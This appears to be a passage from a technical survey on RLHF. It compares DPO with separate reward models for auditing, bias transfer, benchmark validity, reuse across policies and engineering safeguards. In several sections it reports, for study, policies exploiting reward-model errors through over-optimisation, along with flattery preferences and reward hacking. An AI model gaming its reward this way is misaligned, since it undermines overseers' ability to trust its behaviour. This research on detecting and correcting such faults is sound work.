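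These results are not a reason to drop the reward model, because the remedy uses one and DPO has the same problem, as Appendix A.12 shows. Every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, so a team that corrects a DPO policy's implicit reward after training is in the same position as one that corrects a separate reward model. A version of Theorem 3.9 holds for tests that compare responses to the same prompt, as RewardBench does.

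Most corrections for DPO instead change the loss or the data and train the model again. R-DPO, for example, adds a length term to the loss. Under ideal conditions, it produces the same policy as subtracting a fixed length penalty from the reward, the correction that backfired in the trivia experiment. Lamparth and colleagues expect audit scores to be just as uninformative for these methods, though their proof does not cover them. Comparing the policy before and after the correction works for all of them.

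### How much of a planted bias gets through

Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, measured how much of a known bias passes from a reward model to a policy while developing a way to detect whether a company had trained on documents it had promised not to use. They planted a rare marker in 1% of the documents and biased the feedback to favor responses with an odd stylistic feature, such as a short string of emoji, whenever the marker appeared. They then trained reward models on this feedback and small language models on the rewards.

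On two datasets, the marker raised the reward for the odd style by 0.48 and 0.53. It raised the log-probability the trained policy gave that style by only about 0.08 and 0.12, which made the style 8% and 13% more likely. Chen and colleagues divide the increases in log-probability by the increases in reward and conclude that 17–23% of the bias reached the policy.

That percentage should not be applied to other reward models, because it is a change in log-probability divided by a difference in reward, and that ratio depends on β. By the formula for the optimal policy, a reward gap of 0.48 could shift the log-probability by roughly 0.48 at β = 1 and by 4.8 at β = 0.1. The bias was also rare and artificial. As happened with OpenAI's goblins, a small preference in a reward can grow into a habit that users notice.

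Chen and colleagues trained 50 policies on each dataset with the planted bias and 50 without the documents used to plant it. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the clean policies, their test caught 67% of the policies trained with the bias on one dataset and 60% on the other. In the rest, the bias was too weak to distinguish from chance. A team that finds a bias of this size in its reward model therefore cannot be sure that a particular training run will pass it on to the policy.

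### Do better scores mean better policies?

Teams also test reward models to choose between them. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) checked whether reward models chosen this way train better policies. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models scored the responses. The researchers turned each reward model's scores into a preference dataset and trained a policy on it with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes comparing the policies, without knowing which was which.

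The choice of reward model made a modest difference. The best policy was rated 38 points above the untrained Llama model, which corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the untrained model, though within the margin of error. The lowest-rated policy had learned from the largest reward model, which had 340 billion parameters.

Among these nine reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse policies. Frick and colleagues suggest a reason that fits the sceptic's argument: existing benchmarks often contain rejected responses that were deliberately altered or provoked, which differ from the mistakes a policy makes by itself. They built their own benchmark, PPE, from ordinary responses. A reward model's accuracy on PPE's 16,038 pairs from Chatbot Arena best predicted its policy's rating, with a reported correlation of 0.77.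 Predictions improved when they judged each reward model by its weaker subjects, perhaps because a policy can exploit any subject in which its reward model is unreliable.

This is the best evidence that testing a reward model can predict what the policy will do, but the conditions were favourable. The test pairs and the final votes came from the same website. Frick and colleagues picked the winning measure from a large set after seeing the results. With only nine reward models, a measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The two reward models that produced the best policies belong to the Athene family, which some of the same researchers had developed.

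RewardBench predicted results better in another study. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of deliberate labelling error, and RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-N results and 0.61 with PPO results. Those reward models ranged from good to poor, whereas Frick and colleagues compared models that were already near the top. A general benchmark may be able to identify a bad reward model and still be useless for picking the best of several good ones.

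### A safeguard or an early warning?

A team learns more when a reward model fails a test than when it passes. A preference for flattery, like the one Shapira and colleagues found, gives the team a reason to stop and a specific behaviour to look for later, even though it may have only a small effect on the policy, as the planted bias did.

If a reward model passes a test for a particular fault, the team can worry less about that fault on responses like those it tested, as long as the policy stays close to the reference model. Heavy optimisation can still lead the policy to a rare response that the test missed. Correcting a bias in the reward model may have shifted it to a feature that nobody measured, and the policy may keep a habit from pre-training that the reward neither encourages nor discourages. A team can find these problems only by examining the policy's own responses, which is as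 easy with DPO as with a separate reward model.

For the decision to release a model, the main drawback of a single-stage method is the loss of an early warning. That warning is worth less when a wasted training run costs less, and a wasted run usually costs much less with DPO.

The loss is more serious when training will continue. Suppose a policy gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 responses. A test of 1,000 responses has a 1% chance of catching it. With a separate reward model, the team can write the dangerous answer and score it against a safe one. A higher score for the dangerous answer suggests that further training may make it common. A DPO policy's log-ratio shows only what past training did to that answer, and it has the weaknesses that Razin and colleagues found on reworded text. Before the next round of DPO, the team can search the new preference pairs for similar answers,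 but if it finds none, it has no score for that round until it has trained the policy.

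## Can a reward model be reused on other policies?

A reward model needs only a prompt and a response, so a team can use it to score responses from any policy, including one created after the reward model was trained. DPO produces a policy, which the team can keep along with the reference model, but it doesn't produce a separate reward model. How much a team loses by not having one depends on how well reward models score responses from new policies, and on how much of that scoring a DPO-trained policy can do.

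### One scorer, several jobs

Suppose a reward model gives the blue-sky answers A, B and C scores of 1, 0 and 2, and two policies each write four answers. Policy 1 writes A, B, C and A, and policy 2 writes B, A, B and B. The team can use the eight scores in at least five ways:

- **Best-of-N.** With N = 4, the team shows users C from policy 1 and A from policy 2, without training either policy.
- **Filtering.** It keeps the four answers that score at least 1 as examples for fine-tuning. Meta used reward models to select training data for Llama 2 and Llama 3, according to *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025).
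- **Labelling pairs.** It pairs the best and worst answers from each policy, C with B and A with B, for a round of DPO.
- **Reinforcement learning.** It makes C more likely in policy 1 and A more likely in policy 2, because each scored above its policy's average.
- **Comparing releases.** Policy 1 averages 1 and policy 2 averages 0.25. This comparison is unfair if one of the policies trained against the same reward model, since over-optimisation may have inflated its score.

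The benefit still depends on the policy. If policy 1 writes C 20% of the time, best-of-4 returns it 59% of the time. If policy 2 writes C 10% of the time, best-of-4 returns it 34% of the time.

A team can also keep its scorers and change the balance between them. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) leave the policy frozen and score each response by taking its helpfulness score from a reward model and subtracting λ times its harm score from a cost model. They choose λ from a small sample of responses so that average harm stays within a limit. Best-of-N gave the best results of the decoding methods they tried and came close to methods that retrain the policy. Suppose a policy is equally likely to give full or cautious instructions, with helpfulness scores of 2 and 1 and harm scores of 1 and 0. At β = 1, a limit of 0.2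 requires λ = 2.39. If the policy instead gives the full instructions 80% of the time, the same limit requires λ = 3.77. The team can use the same two scorers for both policies but has to set λ again for each.

### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues designed their benchmark to predict how useful a reward model will be in practice. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. In every domain except Ties, the reward model has to score the one right response above three wrong ones, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

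| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoid responses with factual errors, some of them subtle |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Find the response that obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Mathematics | 183 | Find the correct solution |
| Safety | 450 | Tell appropriate refusals and compliance from inappropriate ones |
| Focus | 495 | Find the response that answers the question asked |
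| Ties | 102 | Score all correct answers above all wrong ones, with little difference between the correct ones |

For RewardBench 2, programs checked the instruction-following responses, people checked every mathematics and safety item, and two language models had to agree on the factuality labels. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench, and the best one tested averaged 84.1.

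Malik and colleagues tested whether these scores predict best-of-N results. They had one policy, an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with only supervised fine-tuning, write 16 responses to each prompt from seven other tests, and had 113 reward models each pick the best response. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its picks was 0.87. The reward models ranged from poor to excellent, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The experiment also compares many reward models on one policy rather than one reward model across several policies. With stronger policies, the choice of reward model mattered less because so many of the 16 answers were right.

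The results were different with reinforcement learning, where Malik and colleagues trained the same Tülu policy with PPO against 17 reward models. The last two columns of the table average different sets of tests, so their scores can be compared only within each column.

| Reward model's starting point and data | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, data including the Tülu preference pairs | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
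| Tülu 3, a different set of pairs (Skywork) | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Tülu 3, deliberately flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The policy scored 54.1 before PPO. The Llama-based reward models were the best at picking responses but barely improved the policy. One of them was trained on the same Tülu pairs as six of the Tülu-based reward models, so the starting model was the main difference. It beat those six by at least 9 points on RewardBench 2, but the policy trained with it scored at least 3 points lower than the policies trained with them. A weaker KL penalty did not close the gap.

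Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model and the policy should share a lineage. This is stricter than requiring the same model family, because Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and a pre-trained Llama model, and differ only in their training after that. The evidence covers just one policy and three reward models from the other lineage, and it does not show why lineage matters. Malik and colleagues did find that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, which might push a policy towards a style that does not suit it.

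The paper recommends copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own starting model, instead of reusing the weights. This narrows the advantage of a separate reward model over DPO, because a DPO team can reuse preference data too. In this experiment, DPO on the Tülu pairs reached 60.3, about the same as the nine well-matched reward models.

### Why an accurate scorer can be a poor teacher

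In reinforcement learning, unlike in best-of-N, the gaps between scores matter. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses a policy usually produces, however accurately the reward model ranks responses.

Take two reward models that score answers from −1 to 1. D is a nonsensical answer that the policy writes once in 10,000 attempts.

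| | C (correct, clear) | A (correct, dull) | B (wrong) | D (nonsense) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | −1.00 |
| Reward model 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −0.90 |

Reward model 1 ranks all four answers correctly, while reward model 2 wrongly puts D above B. Best-of-4 gives practically the same results with either. But if the policy writes A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, C scores 0.011 above the average under reward model 1 and 1.1 above it under reward model 2. At the start of training, the push towards C is therefore 100 times weaker with the more accurate reward model. Both reward models already use the same scale, but in reward model 1 the gap between the rare answer D and the other three covers nearly all of it.

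The theorem measures the spread by the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses. The time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\big(\text{average variance of the reward}\big)^{-1/3},$$

so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum tenfold. The result assumes exact gradients and very small training steps.

Razin, Wang and colleagues tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using ArmoRM as a substitute for people's true preferences. They trained five reward models that ranked 59–66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly, with reward variances of 0.31 to 0.63. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model by shrinking the differences between ArmoRM's scores, which cut the variance to 0.11. It improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Early in training, an imperfect reward model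 could improve the policy more than ArmoRM did, but with longer training against the imperfect model, true quality leveled off sooner and sometimes fell.

After one pass through the data, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy alone was negative, but this result comes from a handful of reward models, one of which was built to be accurate but ineffective.

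Because the variance of its rewards depends on the policy, a reward model can become less useful as policies improve. Suppose a reward model gives correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0. The variance is 0.25 for a policy that is right half the time and about 0.01 for one that is right 99% of the time. When Razin, Wang and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama policies against four public reward models, the best reward model differed from policy to policy. One reward model had the highest variance for every policy, and training against it raised its own score the most, but it did not produce the best policy because it was inaccurate.

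Before reusing a reward model, a team can measure the spread of its scores with little compute by scoring a few responses per prompt from the new policy. It is unknown whether a low spread explains why the Llama-based reward models failed.

Reuse can also fail between groups of users. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) paired good responses that differed mainly in whether they met one user's needs. The best judge tested, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly at most 76% of the time, though it did not see the user's history.

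### Steering another model with a DPO policy

A DPO-trained policy and its reference model can also act on other models. The simplest method, known as emulated fine-tuning or proxy-tuning, multiplies a larger model's probabilities by the ratio between the small tuned model's and the small untuned model's:

$$\pi_{\text{steered}}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{large}}(y)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{untuned}}(y)}$$

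Suppose a large model writes A, B and C with probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. In the earlier example, the small policy's probabilities moved from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.433, 0.096 and 0.471. Applying those ratios to the large model gives 0.41, 0.03 and 0.56, exactly what training it on the original rewards would give at β = 1. This method is only approximate when applied token by token, like the earlier method for combining several policies, and both models must use the same token vocabulary.

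Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, avoid the shared vocabulary by using the log-ratio only as a score:

1. The large model writes several short continuations of each partial response.
2. The small pair scores every partial response by its log-ratio so far.
3. The search keeps the best few and repeats from step 1 until the responses are complete, then returns the one with the highest score.

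An ordinary reward model is trained on complete responses, so its scores for half-finished ones are less reliable. A log-ratio is a sum over tokens, and in theory each partial sum reflects how well the response is likely to end. In the earlier example, a correct explanation follows "Air" 90% of the time and "Sunlight" 30% of the time. If the reference model starts with each word half the time, the optimal policy's log-ratio is 0.23 after "Air" and −0.29 after "Sunlight".

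One test used the DPO-trained Zephyr-7B-β and its untuned version to steer larger models. Llama 3 70B Instruct's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 34.4% to 37.9%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct's rose from 16.0% to 20.1%, although its weights are not public. Zephyr's own win rate was only about 10%. Single-stage training can therefore produce a reusable signal, even for a stronger model from another developer. The competing methods used the same pairs of small models, so the test does not show whether a separate reward model would have steered better.

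Later work extends the idea in several directions:

- *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) converts models' predictions from tokens to bytes, so that proxy-tuning works across vocabularies. A steered Llama 3.1 consistently beat both its unsteered version and the small tuned model.
- *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) shows how to calculate one model's probability for text in another model's tokens.
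- *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) uses the log-ratio to create training data for a stronger model, so the small pair is no longer needed once training ends.
- *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) applies the same difference to flow models, which generate output by gradually transforming noise. The large and small models have to come from the same family.
- *PoEM* (2026) combines the log-probabilities of existing policies to predict what reinforcement learning on a new reward would produce. The combination is exact in theory when the new reward is a weighted sum of the old ones, and often a fair approximation when it is not.

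### PRIME: an implicit reward with its own weights

The implicit reward can come from a model other than the policy being trained. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes PRIME, which trains a second language model only as a scorer. That model's score is an implicit reward, as in DPO, but the policy has separate weights.

The scorer learns from whole answers that a program marks right or wrong, but its log-ratios provide a reward for every token, so nobody has to label individual steps. Suppose a policy works out 17 × 24 as 20 × 24 = 480, 3 × 24 = 72, and 480 − 72 = 418. At β = 1, the scorer might give the three steps 0.18, 0.22 and −1.39. The total of −0.99 corresponds to a 27% chance that the answer is right, and the negative score on the last step shows where the mistake is. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which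 introduced this kind of scorer, found that adding step labels brought no improvement.

PRIME adds these token rewards to the program's score for the whole answer. After 240 training steps, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 41.0 on seven mathematics and coding tests, compared with 36.9 when trained on the program's score alone.

A team could test, freeze or replace this scorer without changing the policy, but the results give little reason to reuse it on another policy. When Cui and colleagues froze a scorer, it was accurate at first but became less accurate as the policy changed, while scorers that kept learning from the policy's latest answers improved. A scorer trained beforehand on 500,000 extra responses also did worse than one that began as a copy of the policy's initial checkpoint. PRIME's scorer must also use the policy's tokenizer, because each reward is for a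 particular token.

PRIME also needs tasks with right and wrong answers. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) relaxes this requirement by training a similar scorer on pairs of better and worse attempts. It uses a DPO-style loss, with the previous version of the policy as the reference model.

### Choosing a scorer to reuse

Computing an implicit reward requires two models, so scoring with a pair of 7-billion-parameter models takes roughly as much computation as scoring with one 14-billion-parameter reward model. PRIME can do without a separate reference model by using the policy's own recent probabilities instead, with similar results. Search adds more computation because the large model generates many continuations that are discarded. In their smaller experiments, Zhou and colleagues generated 16 continuations for every five tokens they kept.

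| Use on another policy | Separate reward model | DPO policy and its reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, filtering and labelling | The best choice, and benchmark scores are a useful guide | Workable if the responses resemble its training data, but usually less accurate |
| Steering a response as it is written | Possible, but the scores for partial responses are less reliable | Well suited, and a shared vocabulary is needed only for some methods |
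| Reinforcement learning | Depends on the policy, so it needs a short trial run first | Little direct evidence |

A separate reward model is most clearly an advantage for ranking finished responses from many policies. For reinforcement learning, a team that switches to a policy from another lineage should expect to train a new reward model, though the preference data is still worth keeping.

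## Which engineering practices restore the separation?

A team that trains with DPO can regain some of the control, testing and reuse that a separate reward model offers. The easiest ways require little more than keeping files. The most demanding bring a separate reward model back into training, which adds back some of the work that DPO avoided.

### Keep everything the implicit reward depends on

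To compute an implicit reward later, a team needs the trained policy, the reference checkpoint and β. It also needs the exact version of the preference data if it wants to know what the policy learned from. Storage is cheap, since a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If other training follows DPO, the team should also save the policy from the end of DPO. If the team trained only a LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights) on top of the reference model, it can save the adapter and one full copy of the model, because removing the adapter gives back the reference model.

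A dataset's owner can change its contents, so the name alone doesn't record which data was used. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) identifies its copy of NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset by a 40-character code that belongs to a single revision.

Verma recommends attaching a small file, called a run manifest, to every checkpoint and every reported number. Several of its entries record settings that affect log-ratios. One is a fingerprint of the chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the model's begins. A different template can change the probability of every response. Numerical precision also matters, because a log-ratio is often a small difference between two large numbers. In one of Verma's tests, calculating a KL divergence in 32-bit instead of 64-bit arithmetic changed a decision about whether to accept a modification.

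The manifest should also list software versions and launch settings. Verma reran, on newer software, a tool that speeds up text generation by guessing several tokens ahead. The share of guesses the main model accepted fell from about 28% to 0.05%. Verma could not isolate the cause because some of the original settings were missing.

These records make it possible to test and reuse the implicit reward, which is much less accurate without the right reference model. But the archived score still has all the weaknesses of an implicit reward, including sensitivity to wording.

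### Train a reward model only as a check

The team can train an ordinary reward model on the same pairs and use it only as a check. This takes one more training run but no text generation. Because the policy never trains against the check model, it cannot learn to exploit that model's errors. Razin and colleagues' results suggest that the check model will judge reworded answers better than the policy's log-ratio does, so the pairs on which the two disagree are worth reading.

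Here is an example with invented numbers. A team has 10,000 preference pairs and holds out 1,000. It uses the other 9,000 to train both a DPO policy and a check model, then notes which response each scores higher in every held-out pair. They pick the same response in 880 pairs and different responses in 120. In each of the 120, exactly one of them must match the labeller's choice. The check model matches it 75 times and the log-ratio 45 times. The team sorts the pairs by the most obvious difference between the two responses:

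| Difference between the responses | Held-out pairs | Disagreements | Check model matches label | Log-ratio matches label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One is much longer | 400 | 44 (11%) | 24 | 20 |
| One refuses, the other answers | 60 | 24 (40%) | 19 | 5 |
| One endorses a user's mistake | 40 | 12 (30%) | 7 | 5 |
| None of these | 500 | 40 (8%) | 25 | 15 |

Length accounts for the most disagreements, but only because so many pairs differ in length. The 19–5 split on refusals is the main finding, because a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time if the check model and the log-ratio were equally likely to be right. The 7–5 split on users' mistakes could easily be chance.

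The team should now read the 19 pairs. If, in most of them, the labeller chose the answer but the log-ratio is higher for the refusal, then DPO has made those refusals more likely relative to the chosen answers. The team would then have a reason to sample the policy on similar prompts and count how often it refuses.

The comparison can miss errors or leave their cause unclear. If both scorers contradicted the label in 200 of the 880 pairs on which they agree, either the labels would be wrong or the scorers would share a mistake, and counting disagreements would not show which. If labellers consistently rewarded flattery, the comparison would probably miss it, because the check model, the log-ratio and the labels would all agree. Refusals may also be shorter or more formal than answers, so the table does not prove that refusing caused the disagreement.

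Some disagreement is also training noise, which a team can measure by training a second check model with a different random seed. If the two check models disagree on 100 of the 1,000 pairs, a total of 120 is unremarkable, although the concentration in refusals might still be real.

### Label fresh responses between rounds of DPO

A reward model can also label fresh responses from the policy for further rounds of DPO. Before each round, the team can test or replace the reward model, or change the weights on different aims.

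Swamy and colleagues' experiments are the best evidence that the practice improves the policy. Most of the added work is generating text, which DPO was meant to avoid. With 10,000 prompts and five responses to each, a team must generate and score 50,000 responses every round.

Prominent open recipes of 2025 and 2026 each do part of this. The Olmo 3 team used GPT-4.1 as a separate judge, but only before DPO began. NVIDIA uses a separate reward model to judge fresh responses from its recent Nemotron models, but updates the models with reinforcement learning instead of DPO.

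Archiving checkpoints matters more when training is repeated in rounds. If each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference model, the log-ratio between the final policy and its reference covers only the last round. Suppose the probability of the clear blue-sky answer, C, rises from 0.20 to 0.35 in one round and to 0.50 in the next. At β = 1, C's implicit rewards are 0.56 and 0.36. Their sum, 0.92, is the log-ratio between the final policy and the original reference model. The team can compute this total from those two checkpoints, but it also needs the intermediate checkpoint to find out which round introduced a fault.

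### Let a reward model weight the pairs

Instead of choosing the labels, a reward model can decide how much each label counts. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, first trains a reward model on the preference pairs and records the gap h between its scores for the chosen and rejected responses. DPO then trains the policy as usual, with the loss for each pair multiplied by a weight:

$$w(h) = \begin{cases} \sigma(c\,h)\,/\,\sigma(h) & \text{if } h > -\tau \\ 1 & \text{if } h \le -\tau \end{cases}$$

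The number c is above 1 when the gap is smaller than a threshold τ, exactly 1 at τ, and below 1 when the gap is larger. This is meant to make the model learn more from subtle preferences and less from obvious ones.

Suppose the reward model scores C above the dull answer A by 1, which predicts that 73% of labellers will prefer C. Let c range between 0.5 and 2, with τ = 2 and a fairly sharp transition (λ = 2 in Rho's formula). For this pair, c is 1.68. A label in favour of C gets a weight of 1.15, and a label in favour of A gets 0.58. These weights raise C's share of the support from 73% to 84%, and the gap between the policy's implicit rewards for C and A converges to 1.68 instead of 1.

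The method shrinks the gap much less for obvious pairs. If the reward model scores C above some gibberish by 4, the implicit rewards settle 3.90 apart, rather than the roughly 2 that c = 0.51 would give. This is because a label that favours the gibberish has h = −4, so it falls under the second line of the formula and keeps its full weight. Rho's Proposition 4.1 gives the target as c times the gap for every pair, but with the second line in place, this holds only for gaps below τ. Above τ, the weighting cannot reduce the gap by more than log 2, or 0.69.

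The second line is there for stability. Without it, a label that strongly contradicts the reward model would get an enormous weight. When Rho reversed the labels on 30% of the training pairs, all with large gaps, gradients spiked by orders of magnitude in the version without this safeguard. The full method stayed about as stable as DPO.

Rho tested Margin Adaptive DPO on Reddit summaries with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A language model judged each comparison twice, with the order of the summaries swapped, and a win counted only if both verdicts agreed. The method's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 31 to 35 percentage points against DPO, but by only 2 to 11 points against β-DPO, which adjusts β for each batch of pairs without a reward model.

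| Compared with the untrained Qwen model | Wins minus losses, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| DPO | 42–45 |
| Reduced weight on obvious pairs only | 48–52 |
| Increased weight on subtle pairs only | 80–83 |

Most of the benefit came from the subtle pairs, as expected from the arithmetic above. The results cover only one model and one task. Rho's baselines also do not include two-stage training with the same reward model, so the results don't show whether weighting is a good use of a reward model that a team already has.

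The practice requires training a reward model and tuning four extra settings. In return, the team can test the reward model before training the policy. It can also list the pairs whose labels the reward model strongly contradicts and check them for mistakes. Control over the policy is limited because the weights are always positive, so the reward model can make a label that favours flattery count for less but cannot reverse it.

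### Test the preference data

In two-stage training, the reward model specifies which responses to reinforce, and the team can query it. In DPO, the preference pairs are the specification, so the team should check which traits they favor before training on them.

*Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* describes a way to do this. The method first converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks such lists down into a small number of active features, to find features that people can name, such as "provides a multi-paragraph response using headers". Finally, it selects the features that predict which response people chose. In six widely used datasets, five to ten such features accounted for much of the preference signal.

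*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026), the fuller version of this work, distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. If no pair in a dataset contrasts a refusal with an answer, the dataset cannot show what annotators think of refusals. On the chatbot comparison site LMArena, Movva and colleagues found that users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance. This is the strongest evidence that reading the data can prevent a fault, since the team found and corrected the preference without a reward model.

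*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) summarises a preference dataset as a short list of written principles, then tests the list by having a language model annotate the data with it. The principles can help detect annotators' biases.

A description in words is most useful with a number attached. Suppose that among pairs that differ only in whether they have headers, the response with headers wins 62% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, headers add log(0.62/0.38), or 0.49, to the reward. At β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of using headers by 1.6. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by about 130. A mild preference in the dataset can therefore become a strong one in the policy, so the team should record β next to any such finding.

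Data tests should also check how annotators produced the labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that annotators who have no real opinion about a routine exchange, such as a greeting, will still rate it because the task requires a rating. Annotators under time pressure judge by superficial features, and those who share values may still differ on what "helpful" means. The paper suggests filtering out generic exchanges, monitoring completion times and reviewing unusually fast annotations.

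When several people label each pair, a team can check whether strong preferences are more reliable than weak ones. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* describes a test for HelpSteer3, whose annotators rate their preference from −3 to 3. The test hides one annotator's rating, keeps only the pairs on which all the others favour the same response, and checks whether the hidden rating is more likely to agree with the others when theirs are stronger. A positive result would not show whether the better response was much better or only easier to recognise as better.

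None of these tests requires training a policy, so they restore some of the early warning that a reward model gives. But they describe only the data, and the policy may generalise from it in unexpected ways.

### Change the text and score it again

Perturbation tests work on any scorer, whether a reward model or a log-ratio. The tester alters a prompt or response in a way that should not affect its quality and measures how far the probability the scorer assigns to the better response falls. If response C outscores response B by 2 points before translation into French and by 1 point after, that probability drops from 88% to 73%.

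*Reward Auditor* turns this into a statistical test. It calculates the drop for every pair in a test set, then divides the average drop by the standard deviation to get an effect size. To check whether chance could explain the result, it randomly flips the signs of the drops many times and counts how often the new average is at least as large as the real one. A scorer fails if the drop is statistically significant and larger than a limit the user sets.

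The test covers five changes to prompts, such as typing errors and an irrelevant web link, and five to responses, such as synonyms, extra length and translation. Translating the responses significantly reduced the confidence of 22 of the 26 scorers tested on chat. Changes to responses generally did more damage than changes to prompts.

Two of the 26 were DPO policies. Tülu 2 13B showed no significant drop on any of the ten changes, while SOLAR 10.7B dropped significantly on all five changes to responses and had the largest effect sizes in the audit for added length and structure. Two models are too few to judge implicit rewards in general, but the difference between them is a good reason to test each DPO policy individually. The test also shows only whether a scorer is steady, so a scorer that is consistently wrong would pass.

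*Reward Auditor* also gives some evidence that these drops affect policies. It trained two policies against each of ten reward models, five with small drops and five with large ones. One policy was trained on ordinary chat data, and the other on the same kind of data with the altered prompts and response styles mixed in. GPT-5 then compared the two policies while ignoring style. The larger a reward model's drop, the worse its altered-data policy tended to do, with a rank correlation of −0.88. This result probably overstates the relationship, because the experiment left out reward models with mid-sized drops and drew its training data from the same benchmark as the audit.

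### Ask which feature caused the score

A perturbation test checks features the team thought of in advance. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to propose features. Given two responses and the reward model's preference, this explainer suggests features that might account for the difference in scores, such as "restates the user's details". Another language model then adds each feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the lower score rises and the higher one falls, the explanation passes. The paper pairs passing explanations with failing ones and uses the pairs to improve the explainer with DPO.

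For one reward model, the best explainer's suggestions passed in both directions 48% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-4o. Because even the best explainer's suggestions failed more than half the time, a team should rewrite and score again before acting on a suggestion.

The method found six suspicious preferences in a 7-billion-parameter reward model built on Mistral, including preferences for padding, formal wording that shows off expertise, and precise-looking uncertainty ranges. He and colleagues then added such features to rejected responses and retrained the reward model to prefer the better response anyway. Its score on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial tricks, rose from 70.2 to 78.7. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so the explanations contributed only about 2.5 points. On a test of general judging, its score fell from 63.5 to 62.2.

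He et al. tested only explicit reward models, but the rewriting step requires only a score, so a team could apply it to a log-ratio. The team would have to be more careful about wording, because a log-ratio that rises when a response gains a formal phrase may reflect those particular words instead of formality. Testing several different rewrites of the same response would help to separate the two. The correction is also easy to apply, because the team can add the new pairs to its DPO data and retrain. It should then sample from the new policy to check for side effects and, as Lamparth and colleagues advise, repeat the test with at least two reference models.

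### Repair the reward model before the policy

When testing uncovers unsafe behaviour, a team with a separate reward model can work out which part failed. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, put the same difficult prompts to both parts. A judge model rates the policy's response for harm, and the reward model scores a harmful example against a safe one. The combination determines the repair:

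| Policy's response | Reward model's judgement | What to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Wrongly favours harmful text | Reward model |
| Harmful | Correctly scores harmful text low | Policy |
| Harmful | Wrongly favours harmful text | Both |

Liang and colleagues first fine-tune the reward model on its failures, mixed with general data and with examples that discourage needless refusals, and then train the policy against the repaired reward model. If they trained the policy first, the reward would still favour some of the behaviour they wanted to remove.

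They tested this on a 1.7-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter reward model:

| | Before repair | Both repaired with a general safety dataset | Policy alone repaired with ARES data | Both repaired with ARES data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses, HarmBench | 75% | 88% | 86% | 95% |
| Safe responses, StrongReject | 79% | 94% | 94% | 97% |
| Harmless requests refused | 7% | 9% | 9% | 10% |

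The last two columns suggest that repairing the reward model helps, although the policy-only version used 3,000 prompts and the full version about 4,000 examples. The whole process took 13 hours on eight A100 processors. Finding the failures took nine of those hours, retraining the reward model took 2.5 and retraining the policy took 1.5.

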